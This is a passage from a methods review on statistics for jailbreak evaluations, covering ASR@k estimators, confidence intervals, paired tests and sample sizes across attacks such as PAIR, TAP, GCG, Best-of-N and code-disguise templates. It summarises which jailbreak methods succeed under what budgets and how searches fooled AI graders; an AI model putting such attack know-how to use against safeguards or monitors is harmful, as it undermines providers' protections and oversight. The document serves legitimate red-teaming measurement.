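The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator is the number of those choices that include no success. The formula gives the share of sets of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success. With 20 attempts and 2 successes, the chance that a random set of ten misses both is (10/20) × (9/19), or 24%, so the estimate is 76%. The benchmark's ASR@k is the average of these estimates across behaviors. For a behavior with a 10% success chance, running 20 attempts instead of 10 lowers the standard deviation of the ASR@10 estimate from 48 to 29 percentage points.

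Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives a biased estimate. Suppose the true chance of success is 10% and a researcher makes ten attempts. About 35% of the time none succeeds, and the formula gives an ASR@10 of zero. High estimates in other cases don't make up for this, because the formula can't exceed 100%. The average estimate is 49%, while the true value is 65%.

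The unbiased formula requires attempts that are independent and interchangeable. It suits Best-of-N, which samples altered copies of a request, but not the individual queries of PAIR or TAP, which depend on earlier failures. For PAIR and TAP, one complete search must count as one attempt.

### Predicting the result of a thousand attempts

The formula also needs at least $k$ attempts per behavior, which becomes expensive when $k$ is large. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts. They assume that success chances across behaviors follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, $\alpha$, controls how many behaviors have a chance close to zero. With $n$ attempts made and $N$ the number of interest, their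 preferred formula is

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 70% of behaviors break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.4, so it falls from 30% to 12% and ASR@1000 is 88%. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, ASR@1000 would be only 76%. (At one point the paper describes a small $\alpha$ as making risk grow quickly, which reverses its own formula.)

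Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench behaviors with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Over the 12 combinations, its average error was 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the biased formula. In one case, where the attack randomly altered letters in the request to GPT-4.1-mini, the ASR after 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The method predicted 89.4%, and the biased formula predicted 77.2%.

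The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because the biased formula treats any behavior that survives 100 attempts as unbreakable. Still, the average error was below 2 points, which is good for a tenfold extrapolation, and the largest was 6 points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error when assessing a model's safety.

Predictions for much larger numbers of attempts would be less trustworthy. A Beta distribution gives every behavior an above-zero chance of being elicited on each attempt, so the formula predicts that any attack will eventually succeed on every behavior. The judge's false alarms also accumulate as the number of attempts grows.

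### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The estimands must be worth comparing for the claim in question (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must accurately measure its estimand (measurement validity). Confidence intervals don't help with the first condition. It would make no sense to compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, however many patients were in the trial.

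Their main example is a 2023 paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. Its researchers sampled one response to GCG's final suffix for each request, so the 31% is an ASR@1. For their own attack, they sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 decoding settings, and used a classifier to pick the most promising one for the judge, so the 89% is close to an ASR@392. If each response to a request had only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

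So the two numbers don't support the paper's ranking, but the ranking could still be right, because nobody had measured GCG's success over 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search. That would equalize the number of responses, but GCG's search would still use far more computation than sampling 392 responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks beat simply asking many times. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each given about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of asking once without a jailbreak. On a small Llama 2 model, the baseline scored 31% and the best jailbreak 88%, but most of the methods scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without any jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, at least one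 response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

The 83% and the 88% should be compared with caution because they come from different judges, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. They also reviewed the requests themselves. Of the ten in the political activities category, they considered complying a clear violation of the relevant policy for only one, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Part of the 83% may therefore come from requests that a safe model could reasonably answer. Even so, the experiment supports their recommendation that any attack with $k$ attempts should have to beat $k$ plain repetitions of the request.

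### Best, mean and union coverage

Many attacks have settings, such as the instructions for the attacking model or the number of rounds, and papers often report only the setting that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a position paper from May 2026, proposes that researchers publish the ASR of every variant they test, along with the best, the mean and two further measures. The variant sensitivity measure is

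$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of behaviors that at least one variant breaks.

The researchers tested nine variants of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a made-up code, on 100 HarmBench behaviors:

| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
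|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Union coverage exceeded the best single variant's coverage by 18 to 33 points. The paper attributes this gap to different variants working on different behaviors. But trying several variants also means more attempts, and the paper describes no experiment that reran the best variant the same number of times.

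For PAIR on Mistral, the gap could come entirely from the extra attempts. Three sets of instructions, each with the maximum number of rounds, together reached 88%. Three runs of the best set alone would together break about 90% of behaviors if the correlation between runs were 0.30, as it was for Alotaibi and Ahmed's rewriting search on Vicuna, and about 81% if it were 0.62, as it was for the genetic search. Both estimates assume that behaviors' chances of success follow a Beta distribution. Measuring how much the variety of instructions added would require repeat runs.

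The mean and the VSM also depend on which variants the researchers chose to try. Of the 36 bijection variants on Mistral, 15 never succeeded. Excluding them would raise the mean from 16% to 27% and lower the VSM from 0.80 to 0.66, although the attack would be just as dangerous. Union coverage would not change, because a variant that never succeeds adds nothing to it.

The paper considers the objection that the best ASR is the right number because it shows what an attacker can do. It replies that the best ASR describes only an attacker who sticks to one variant, while a real attacker can switch. This is a convincing reason to report union coverage, which matters to a defender whether the extra successes come from using different variants or from making more attempts. It is a less convincing reason to report the mean over variants, since no attacker has to pick settings at random. The mean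 is more useful for showing how much tuning a headline result required.

### Giving attacks equal budgets

Comparing attacks by ASR@k requires a unit for $k$. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model. Every attack without access to a model's internals has to make these calls, and anyone can count them, while the computation inside a commercial model is usually unknown. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

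They gave 11 attacks up to 100 calls per request on five target models and recorded the share of requests broken after each call. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that randomly changes letters started out behind one that uses a model trained to write suffixes, but overtook it by the 15th attempt.

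With 200 requests, TAP's early lead of 17 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Best-of-N's later lead is nine requests, with a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence that Best-of-N catches up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it overtakes TAP. The result also depends on the target, since TAP still led by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 calls against GPT-4o.

Simple attacks did well under equal budgets. A set of eight fixed templates that disguise the request as code succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average over the five targets, more than six of the seven attacks that search using a language model or genetic methods. The exception was ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite the request. It reached 98.7% and needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average, though it may call its own model many times before it sends anything to the target.

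He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's model separately from calls to the target model. This makes sense because attackers face different limits. Someone attacking a private copy of an open model can call it without limit, while someone attacking a hosted service may lose the account after a few refusals but can run a rewriting model at home as often as they like.

### Matching the number to the question

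| Question | What to estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack is better? | The average over runs of ASR@k, for several values of k | The same behaviors, judge and budget for every attack |
| Can an attacker break this defense? | The share of behaviors that any attempt of any attack breaks | A budget that a determined attacker could afford |
| How often will a deployed model give harmful answers? | ASR@k averaged over the attempts that real users make | Requests that resemble actual use |

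ASR@k already accounts for the attacker's retries, so there is no reason to also pick the luckiest run when ranking attacks. Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, here all ten attempts per behavior, and average all the repetitions, as Agarwal and colleagues argue for best-of-N results in reinforcement learning.

To certify a defense, an attack should be scored by its best run, as Qi and colleagues do when they report the most harmful of five runs. Scoring by the best run instead of the average can change how defenses compare. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked two defenses with larger training steps, both had an average harmful score of about 33, but the worse of two runs averages about 45 for RepNoise and 34 for BECON. These figures are rough because they come from only three seeds. An attacker can rerun the attack but not the defense's training, so a claim about one released model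 needs the worst result over attack runs on that model, while a claim about a training method needs the average of those worst results over several trained models.

The best result from a finite test is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a better attack or one more attempt could beat it. If 100 attempts on a behavior all fail, the estimate of ASR@k is zero for every $k$ up to 100. But each attempt could still have a 3% chance of success, in which case another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

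Estimating deployment risk requires knowing how often people retry. Suppose every harmful request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 90% of the people who make such requests try once, and 10% try 100 times. The share who get a harmful answer is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 63%, or about 7%. Ordinary ASR would give 1%, and ASR@100 would give 63%. Nearly nine in ten of the successes come from the people who try 100 times, so a provider that stopped them after ten attempts would reduce the share to about 2% without making the model any better at refusing.

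## Which of the reinforcement learning tools carry over to attack and defense papers?

Bootstrap intervals and performance profiles carry over to jailbreak papers with some changes. The interquartile mean (IQM) and the probability of improvement can help when a study compares many complete runs. When they are computed across a benchmark's behaviors, however, the IQM is misleading and the probability of improvement adds nothing to the success rates. These tools were designed for graded scores, such as points in a video game, but a jailbreak attempt either succeeds or fails, and repeated attempts on the same behavior tend to have the same result.

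In the table's middle column, each data point is one run's ASR over the whole benchmark. This suits comparisons of several shared suffixes or several trained copies of a defense. In the last column, each data point is whether the attack succeeded on one behavior.

| Tool | Across whole runs | Across behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| IQM | Usable, but hides rare successes | Misleads |
| Stratified bootstrap | Carries over with enough runs | Needs changing: resample behaviors too |
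| Performance profile | Carries over | Needs changing: plot success against budget |
| Probability of improvement | Carries over | Adds nothing to the difference in ASR |
| Optimality gap | Needs changing: measure the excess over a tolerated ASR | Equals 1 minus the ASR |

### The interquartile mean

The IQM protects an average from extreme scores, but a list of successes and failures has no outliers to remove.

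The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the top and bottom quarters of outcomes, which can hide an attack's successes. Suppose an attack always breaks 20 of 100 behaviors and never breaks the other 80. Its mean success rate is 20%. The IQM drops 25 failures from the bottom, then all 20 successes and five more failures from the top. The remaining 50 outcomes are all failures, so the IQM is 0.

For any set of successes and failures, the IQM is 0 if the ASR is below 25% and 1 if it is above 75%. A defense that cut the ASR from 24% to 1% would appear to have no effect. For an ASR of $p$ between those limits, the IQM is $2p - 0.5$, which doubles both the differences between attacks and their standard errors, so the comparison becomes no more precise.

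The IQM makes more sense when each run gives one ASR. With ten runs, it drops the two lowest and the two highest and averages the other six, which describes a typical run well. But if two runs break a defense completely and the other eight fail completely, the IQM is again 0, because it drops the two runs a defender most needs to know about.

Each of Gros and Gleave's 18 searches looked for one text that would fool an AI grader. They reported the 75th percentile alongside the mean, because a real attacker could search again and keep the better result. They avoided the maximum because one lucky search could decide it. When GPT-5.4 graded math answers using a simple prompt, the mean attack success rate was 28% and the 75th percentile was 43%.

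### Resampling runs and behaviors

The stratified bootstrap of Agarwal and colleagues resamples runs within each task and keeps the tasks fixed. If an attack paper has one run per behavior, every resample is identical to the original data and the confidence interval has zero width. With a few runs per behavior, the interval is still too narrow because small samples underestimate the spread between runs. The standard error is 29% too small with two runs, 18% with three and 11% with five.

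More runs would fix that, but the interval would still apply only to the behaviors in the benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test represents. NIST notes that evaluators often average the question scores without making clear which they mean. A claim that one attack is stronger than another is usually about the wider set, so supporting it requires resampling behaviors.

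What else to resample depends on which outcomes share a source of randomness. When each behavior has its own search, researchers should draw whole behaviors with replacement, keeping all the runs on each behavior together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions this way, keeping the paraphrases of each question together. When one suffix or trained defense affects every behavior, researchers should also draw whole runs with replacement.

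Gros and Gleave's study shows how to do both. They wanted to know whether a grader resists manipulation better if it receives untrusted text as the result of a tool call, a channel that models are supposed to trust least. Each prompt layout faced six searches from each of three attacking models and the same 60 test items. The researchers then computed an interval for the difference between two layouts:

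1. For each attacking model, draw six of its six searches with replacement.
2. Draw 60 of the 60 test items with replacement, using the same items for both layouts.
3. Recompute every drawn search's ASR on the drawn items, average the searches for each layout and subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

The first step simulates rerunning the attacks, and the second simulates choosing a different test set. Drawing the same items for both layouts means an unusually easy item raises both success rates, so most of its effect cancels in the difference.

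With GPT-5.4 grading math answers, average ASR was 60% for the tool-call layout and 43% for a layout with the instructions in a system message and the untrusted text in an ordinary user message. The interval for the difference was −2 to 38 points, so the study could not establish that the tool call raised ASR in this comparison. Treating the 1,080 outcomes for each layout as independent would have given an interval of about 13 to 21 points and made the difference look conclusive.

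Even the wider interval leaves out some uncertainty. It keeps the three attacking models fixed, as Gros and Gleave point out, so it doesn't cover what a fourth attacker might find. The bootstrap also underestimates the uncertainty from the searches by about 9%, because there are only six searches per attacker.

The choice of summary statistic also affects the result. Compared with the simple prompt, the tool-call layout raised the mean ASR by 32 points (interval 13 to 50) and the 75th percentile by 54 points (interval 7 to 84). A high percentile is closer than the mean to what a persistent attacker achieves, but estimating it precisely takes many more searches.

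Behaviors can also come in related groups, such as several versions of one request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within such groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large. Standard errors for a jailbreak benchmark with near-duplicate requests should also be clustered, which in a bootstrap means resampling whole groups.

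### Why the bootstrap fails for "at least one success"

Resampling attempts causes serious errors when the measure is ASR@k. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this by simulating data with a known answer. There were 100 behaviors with 100 attempts each, and every attempt had a 1% chance of success. The true ASR@100 is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63.4\%.$$

Their bootstrap drew 100 behaviors with replacement, then simulated 100 new attempts at each, using that behavior's observed success rate as the chance of success. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value in only 4% of the simulated datasets.

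This happens because resampling can remove a behavior's only success but can't add one to a behavior that had none. A behavior with one success in 100 attempts has an observed rate of 1%, so all 100 of its simulated attempts fail in about 37% of resamples. A behavior with no successes fails in every resample. Resampling can therefore lower the measured ASR@100 but never raise it. The resampled ASR@100 averages about 47%, and a typical interval runs from about 37% to 57%.

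The same bias appears in the paper's experimental results, where one measured ASR@100 of 62% has an interval of 43% to 63%. Zhang and colleagues state that such intervals are not calibrated, and they use only the lower end as a cautious bound. In the simulation, the lower end never exceeded the true value.

Resampling only the behaviors, while keeping each behavior's attempts fixed, solves this problem. With exactly $k$ attempts per behavior, each behavior counts as one success or failure, and the usual methods for proportions apply. If the attack succeeds on 63 of 100 behaviors, the Wilson interval described below is 53% to 72%. With more than $k$ attempts, researchers can compute the unbiased estimate of ASR@k for each behavior and resample those estimates.

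Union coverage has a similar problem. If researchers resample the variants, an average resample contains only about two thirds of them, so it nearly always covers too few behaviors. Averages don't have this bias, because a resample is as likely to overstate the ordinary ASR as to understate it.

A correct interval for ASR@k can still be wide when successes are rare. Zhang and colleagues repeated one experiment with a new seed and different hardware. The success rate per attempt hardly changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but ASR@100 fell from 15% to 8%. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, ASR@100 depended heavily on how many behaviors they were spread across.

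### What repeated runs are worth

Suppose researchers test an attack on 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. They have 5,000 outcomes, but five outcomes on one prompt partly repeat the same information. With $n$ prompts, $K$ runs per prompt and a correlation of $\phi$ between two runs, the number of independent trials that would give equal precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\phi}.$$

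With the correlation of 0.62 found for the genetic search on Vicuna, 5,000 outcomes from five runs on each of 1,000 prompts are equivalent to 5,000 / 3.48, or about 1,440, independent trials. At an ASR of 80%, the correct margin is ±2.1 percentage points, compared with about ±1.1 if all 5,000 outcomes are treated as independent. Even unlimited runs on these prompts would be equivalent to only 1,000 / 0.62, or about 1,610, independent trials.

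This calculation applies to claims about new prompts. If the claim concerns only these 1,000 prompts, differences in their difficulty no longer add uncertainty, and the 5,000 outcomes give about as much precision as 13,000 independent trials. The formula for 5,000 independent trials therefore gives an interval that is too narrow for new prompts and too wide for these 1,000.

The formula also assumes a separate search for each prompt, so it doesn't apply if five shared suffixes supplied the 5,000 outcomes.

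To avoid this mistake, Miller recommends averaging the runs on each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages. The mistake seems to be common in language model evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the naive standard error is 46% too small.

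Some researchers avoid repeated runs by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero. Agarwal and colleagues object that a fixed seed doesn't show how well an algorithm would do under another seed, and that it may favor some algorithms over others. Miller objects that changing the temperature can change the quantity being measured. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions from one third to 1, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives the more probable answer, and the score rises to 75%. How often a model refuses could shift in the same way.

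### Intervals for successes and failures

For a single count of successes, the bootstrap is unnecessary and often inaccurate. The common alternative, two standard errors on either side of the ASR, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack never succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and suggests certainty.

The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed ASR of $\hat p$ on $n$ behaviors, and with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

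$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The formula moves the center of the interval toward 50% and keeps some width even when every attempt fails. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible count. It leaves out any true success rate that would put the observed count among the highest 2.5% or lowest 2.5% of results. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider.

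| Successes | Two standard errors | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 of 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for computing confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated datasets with 3 to 100 questions each. Intervals based on standard errors and on the bootstrap both contained the true value too rarely. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals based on standard errors contained it 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every dataset size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

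They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about which success rates are plausible. If all rates are equally plausible and an attack succeeds on $S$ of $n$ behaviors, the interval comes from a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. The main simulations favored this method because the true rates came from the distribution it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tested other distributions, the method generally still did at least as well as standard errors.

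Miller, by contrast, recommends standard errors and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. The two positions mostly apply to tests of different sizes. With thousands of questions, all these methods give nearly the same interval. Jailbreak benchmarks often have 100 behaviors or fewer, and a good defense pushes the attack success rate (ASR) toward zero, where the methods differ most. The Wilson interval is therefore a better default for a single ASR.

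None of the intervals in the table accounts for repeated runs on the same behaviors. A rough correction is to use the equivalent number of independent trials in the Wilson formula. Monteuuis and colleagues appear to have used ten prompts with five seeds each. At a correlation of 0.62, their 50 outcomes are equivalent to about 14 independent trials. For an ASR of 80%, the 95% interval is then about 54% to 93%.

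### Comparing two attacks on the same behaviors

In reinforcement learning, the probability of improvement compares runs of two algorithms on the same task. The equivalent here compares two attacks on the same behavior. If attack X succeeds with probability $a$ and attack Y with probability $b$, independently, and a tie counts as half a win, the result is

$$a(1-b) + \tfrac12\bigl[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\bigr] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b).$$

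When each attack either succeeds or fails, the probability of improvement is one half plus half the difference in success rates. An attack with a 10-point lead therefore gets 0.55, which a reader used to reinforcement learning would take as almost equal. Most of the comparisons are ties, because both attacks succeed or both fail, so reporting wins, losses and ties separately is more informative.

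The next table shows two invented comparisons on 100 behaviors. In both, X breaks 60 behaviors and Y breaks 50.

| | Only X succeeds | Only Y succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail | McNemar's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 15 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 0.04 |
| Second comparison | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.34 |

The probability of improvement is 0.55 in both, but the evidence that X is better is much stronger in the first. McNemar's test captures this by ignoring ties. If the attacks are equally good, each remaining behavior is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. With $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the exact two-sided p-value is

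$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(w,l)}\binom{w+l}{j}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{w+l},$$

with a maximum of 1. In the first comparison, it is twice the probability of getting five or fewer heads in 20 tosses.

Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare two attacks that succeeded on 16 and 13 of 100 behaviors. Only the first attack succeeded on ten of the behaviors, and only the second succeeded on seven others, which gives p = 0.63. They left open which attack was stronger.

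*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had more data for the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a defense that queries the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. The defense lowered the ASR from 74% to 65% over 300 attempts. The attack succeeded only without the defense in 43 attempts and only with it in 15, which gives p = 0.0003 in a paired test. A test that ignored the pairing would have given about 0.01.

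However, McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, and the 300 attempts were three runs on each of 100 behaviors. In the extreme case where all three runs on a behavior always agreed, the test would compare about 14 behaviors against 5, for a p-value of about 0.06. The true p-value lies between this one and the one that treats all 300 attempts as independent. Averaging the difference over the three runs for each behavior, then resampling behaviors, would account for the repeated runs.

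The advantage of pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of results agree. Miller gives the variance of the difference as

$$\frac{s_X^2+s_Y^2-2r\,s_X s_Y}{n},$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across $n$ questions, and $r$ is the correlation between those scores. If the standard deviations are equal and $r$ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, which doesn't match this formula.) Pairing costs nothing when both methods have already faced the same behaviors, but it requires results for each behavior, and many papers publish only totals. The software library *evalci* (2026) computes paired and clustered comparisons for language model evaluations, using methods that are all decades old.

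McNemar's test doesn't account for random variation that affects every behavior at once, so comparing two training methods still requires training several models with each.

The probability of improvement becomes useful again when whole runs are compared. In the three-seed comparison of RepNoise and BECON under larger training steps, the average harmful scores were nearly equal. BECON had the lower, better score in six of the nine possible pairs of a RepNoise run and a BECON run, but three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion.

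A modified optimality gap can describe the same data. For a defense, the target becomes a tolerated level of harm, and the gap is the average excess above it. With a tolerated score of 35, BECON's excess is zero in all three runs and RepNoise's averages 6.1 points. Researchers would have to fix the tolerated level before seeing the results, because they could otherwise choose one that favors either defense.

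### Performance profiles

If each behavior is recorded as a single success or failure, a performance profile is a flat line at the attack success rate (ASR), so its threshold has to be set on something other than the score.

For attacks, the most useful replacement for training steps on a learning curve's horizontal axis is the budget, meaning the number of attempts or calls to the target model. The curve then gives the share of behaviors broken within each budget. It shows whether an attack succeeds quickly or only with a large budget, and where the curves of two attacks cross, as those of TAP and Best-of-N did on Llama 3.1. Researchers can draw an uncertainty band by resampling whole behaviors and recomputing the curve each time. As in reinforcement learning, the band applies to each point separately, not to the whole curve.

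The curve also includes the behaviors that never break. Zhang and colleagues report the median number of queries to the first success, but only over the behaviors that broke. By that measure, an attack that broke 5% of behaviors immediately and never broke the rest would look faster than one that broke all of them on the third attempt.

A second kind of profile plots the share of behaviors whose success rate exceeds each threshold, which requires many runs on each behavior. It distinguishes an attack that works half the time on every behavior from one that always works on half of the behaviors and never on the rest, although both have an ASR of 50%.

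With few runs, this profile exaggerates the differences between behaviors. Suppose an attack gets five attempts at each of 100 behaviors, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success. About 19 behaviors will break at least four times and another 19 at most once, so some will look easy and others hard even though all are equally hard. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a similar bias in reinforcement learning profiles that average the runs on each task first. They recommend plotting individual run scores, but that doesn't help when each score is either 0 or 1.

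### Multilevel models

A multilevel model can separate real differences between behaviors from luck. It estimates an effect for each attack or defense and treats the difficulty of the behaviors as random draws from a common distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the model

$$\log\frac{P_{d,i}}{1-P_{d,i}} = \alpha_d + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $P_{d,i}$ is the chance that behavior $i$ breaks under defense $d$, $\alpha_d$ is the effect of the defense and $u_i$ is how easily the behavior breaks. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which lets the effects add up without giving a probability below 0 or above 1.

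The estimated $\sigma$ of 2.73 is a large spread in difficulty. An attack with an overall ASR of 74% would succeed about 90% of the time on a behavior of average difficulty, but only about 35% of the time on one that is a standard deviation harder.

Unlike simple success rates, the model can be used to calculate how similar two safeguards would look if they had nothing in common except the behaviors they were tested on. The expected correlation was 0.49, and the observed average over 15 pairs of safeguards was 0.59, so most of the apparent similarity came from some behaviors being easier to break than others.

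Numbers from the model can't always be used directly in other formulas. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that behavior difficulty accounts for 69% of the variance, measured on the log-odds scale. Using 0.69 as $\phi$ in the formula for repeated runs would be a mistake, because $\phi$ there is the correlation between actual successes and failures.

Researchers can extend the model to include the sources of luck in a particular study. A random effect for each trained copy of a defense, or for each shared suffix, represents luck that affects all behaviors together. Keller and colleagues recommend such models for AI benchmarks partly because researchers can use them to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation. The models also handle unequal numbers of runs. A random effect estimated from two or three training runs will still be very uncertain.

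The models also help with small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests whose questions came in related groups and found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. In that experiment, too, the simulated data followed the model's assumed structure.

Real data may not fit an assumed distribution of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues assumed that some behaviors never break and that the chances for the rest follow a Beta distribution, then fitted this model to one of their experiments. The model gave an ASR@100 of 55%, but they had measured 67% in the same data. Some behaviors broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and the fitted curve could not reproduce this pattern. They drew no conclusions from the model's predictions for larger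 budgets. Anyone who uses such a model should first check that it reproduces the success rates already measured. For a single comparison with the same number of runs on every behavior, averaging the runs and resampling the behaviors is simpler and requires no assumption about the distribution of difficulty.

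## How many runs and prompts does a fair comparison need, and what should a paper report?

A fair comparison needs enough prompts to represent the requests it makes claims about, and enough complete runs to average out luck that affects every prompt in a run. When each prompt gets its own search, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 385 prompts per attack, or fewer if both attacks are tested on the same prompts. When a single search is used for the whole benchmark, three runs per attack are usually too few to establish a 10-point difference, but ten may be enough.

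Suppose a research group has modified GCG and wants to know whether its version, attack X, beats the original, attack Y, against one defended model that a company has released. Each run produces one suffix from 25 training requests. The group then tests the suffix on the prompts, a benchmark of 100 other requests. The pilot data and results for this comparison are invented.

### Fixing the question and the budget

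The group first writes down its estimand, the mean ASR over runs with one response per prompt, because its claim is about which attack is stronger. It also decides that 10 points is the smallest difference worth detecting. The claim is about one released model, so the group doesn't need to retrain the defense.

Both attacks then need the same budget. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate, because a comparison that matches neither is often meaningless. Default GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model over a text) per prompt, so trying every candidate suffix on all 25 training requests takes up to 6.4 million per run. Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG gets much of its success with far fewer steps, so the group should report ASR at several smaller budgets as well as the full one.

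### The number of prompts

The simplest calculation applies when each prompt has a separate search and the two attacks face different prompts. For one search per prompt, Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{p_X(1-p_X)+p_Y(1-p_Y)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the expected success rates and $\delta$ is the difference between them. For a 5% significance level $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With rates of 60% and 50%,

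$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.24+0.25}{0.10^2} \approx 385.$$

At default settings, 385 GCG searches take about 99 million forward passes per attack. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 55% one would take about 1,560 prompts. With 100 prompts per attack, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

Testing both attacks on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, to about 230 if the correlation between their outcomes is 0.4. But none of these numbers applies to a suffix shared across prompts, which counts as one run no matter how many prompts it is tested on.

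### Splitting the variance

For a shared suffix, the group has to separate three sources of variation. Some suffixes work better than others across all prompts, which gives the variance $V_{\text{run}}$. Some prompts are easier to break whatever the suffix, which gives $V_{\text{prompt}}$. Everything else, such as a suffix that happens to suit one particular prompt, goes into $V_{\text{rest}}$. With $S$ runs on the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the mean success rate is

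$$\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{S}+\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{nS}.$$

Adding prompts does not reduce the first term, nor does adding runs reduce the second. When the attack searches separately for each prompt, $V_{\text{run}}$ should be close to zero.

Pairing the attacks on the same prompts removes the part of $V_{\text{prompt}}/n$ that they share. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two attacks' chances of success across prompts. If both attacks have the same variances, the variance of the difference between them is

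$$\frac{2V_{\text{run}}}{S}+\frac{2(1-r)V_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{2V_{\text{rest}}}{nS}.$$

If $r$ is 1, the prompt term disappears. The other two terms remain, because each attack still has its own luck.

### What a pilot can measure

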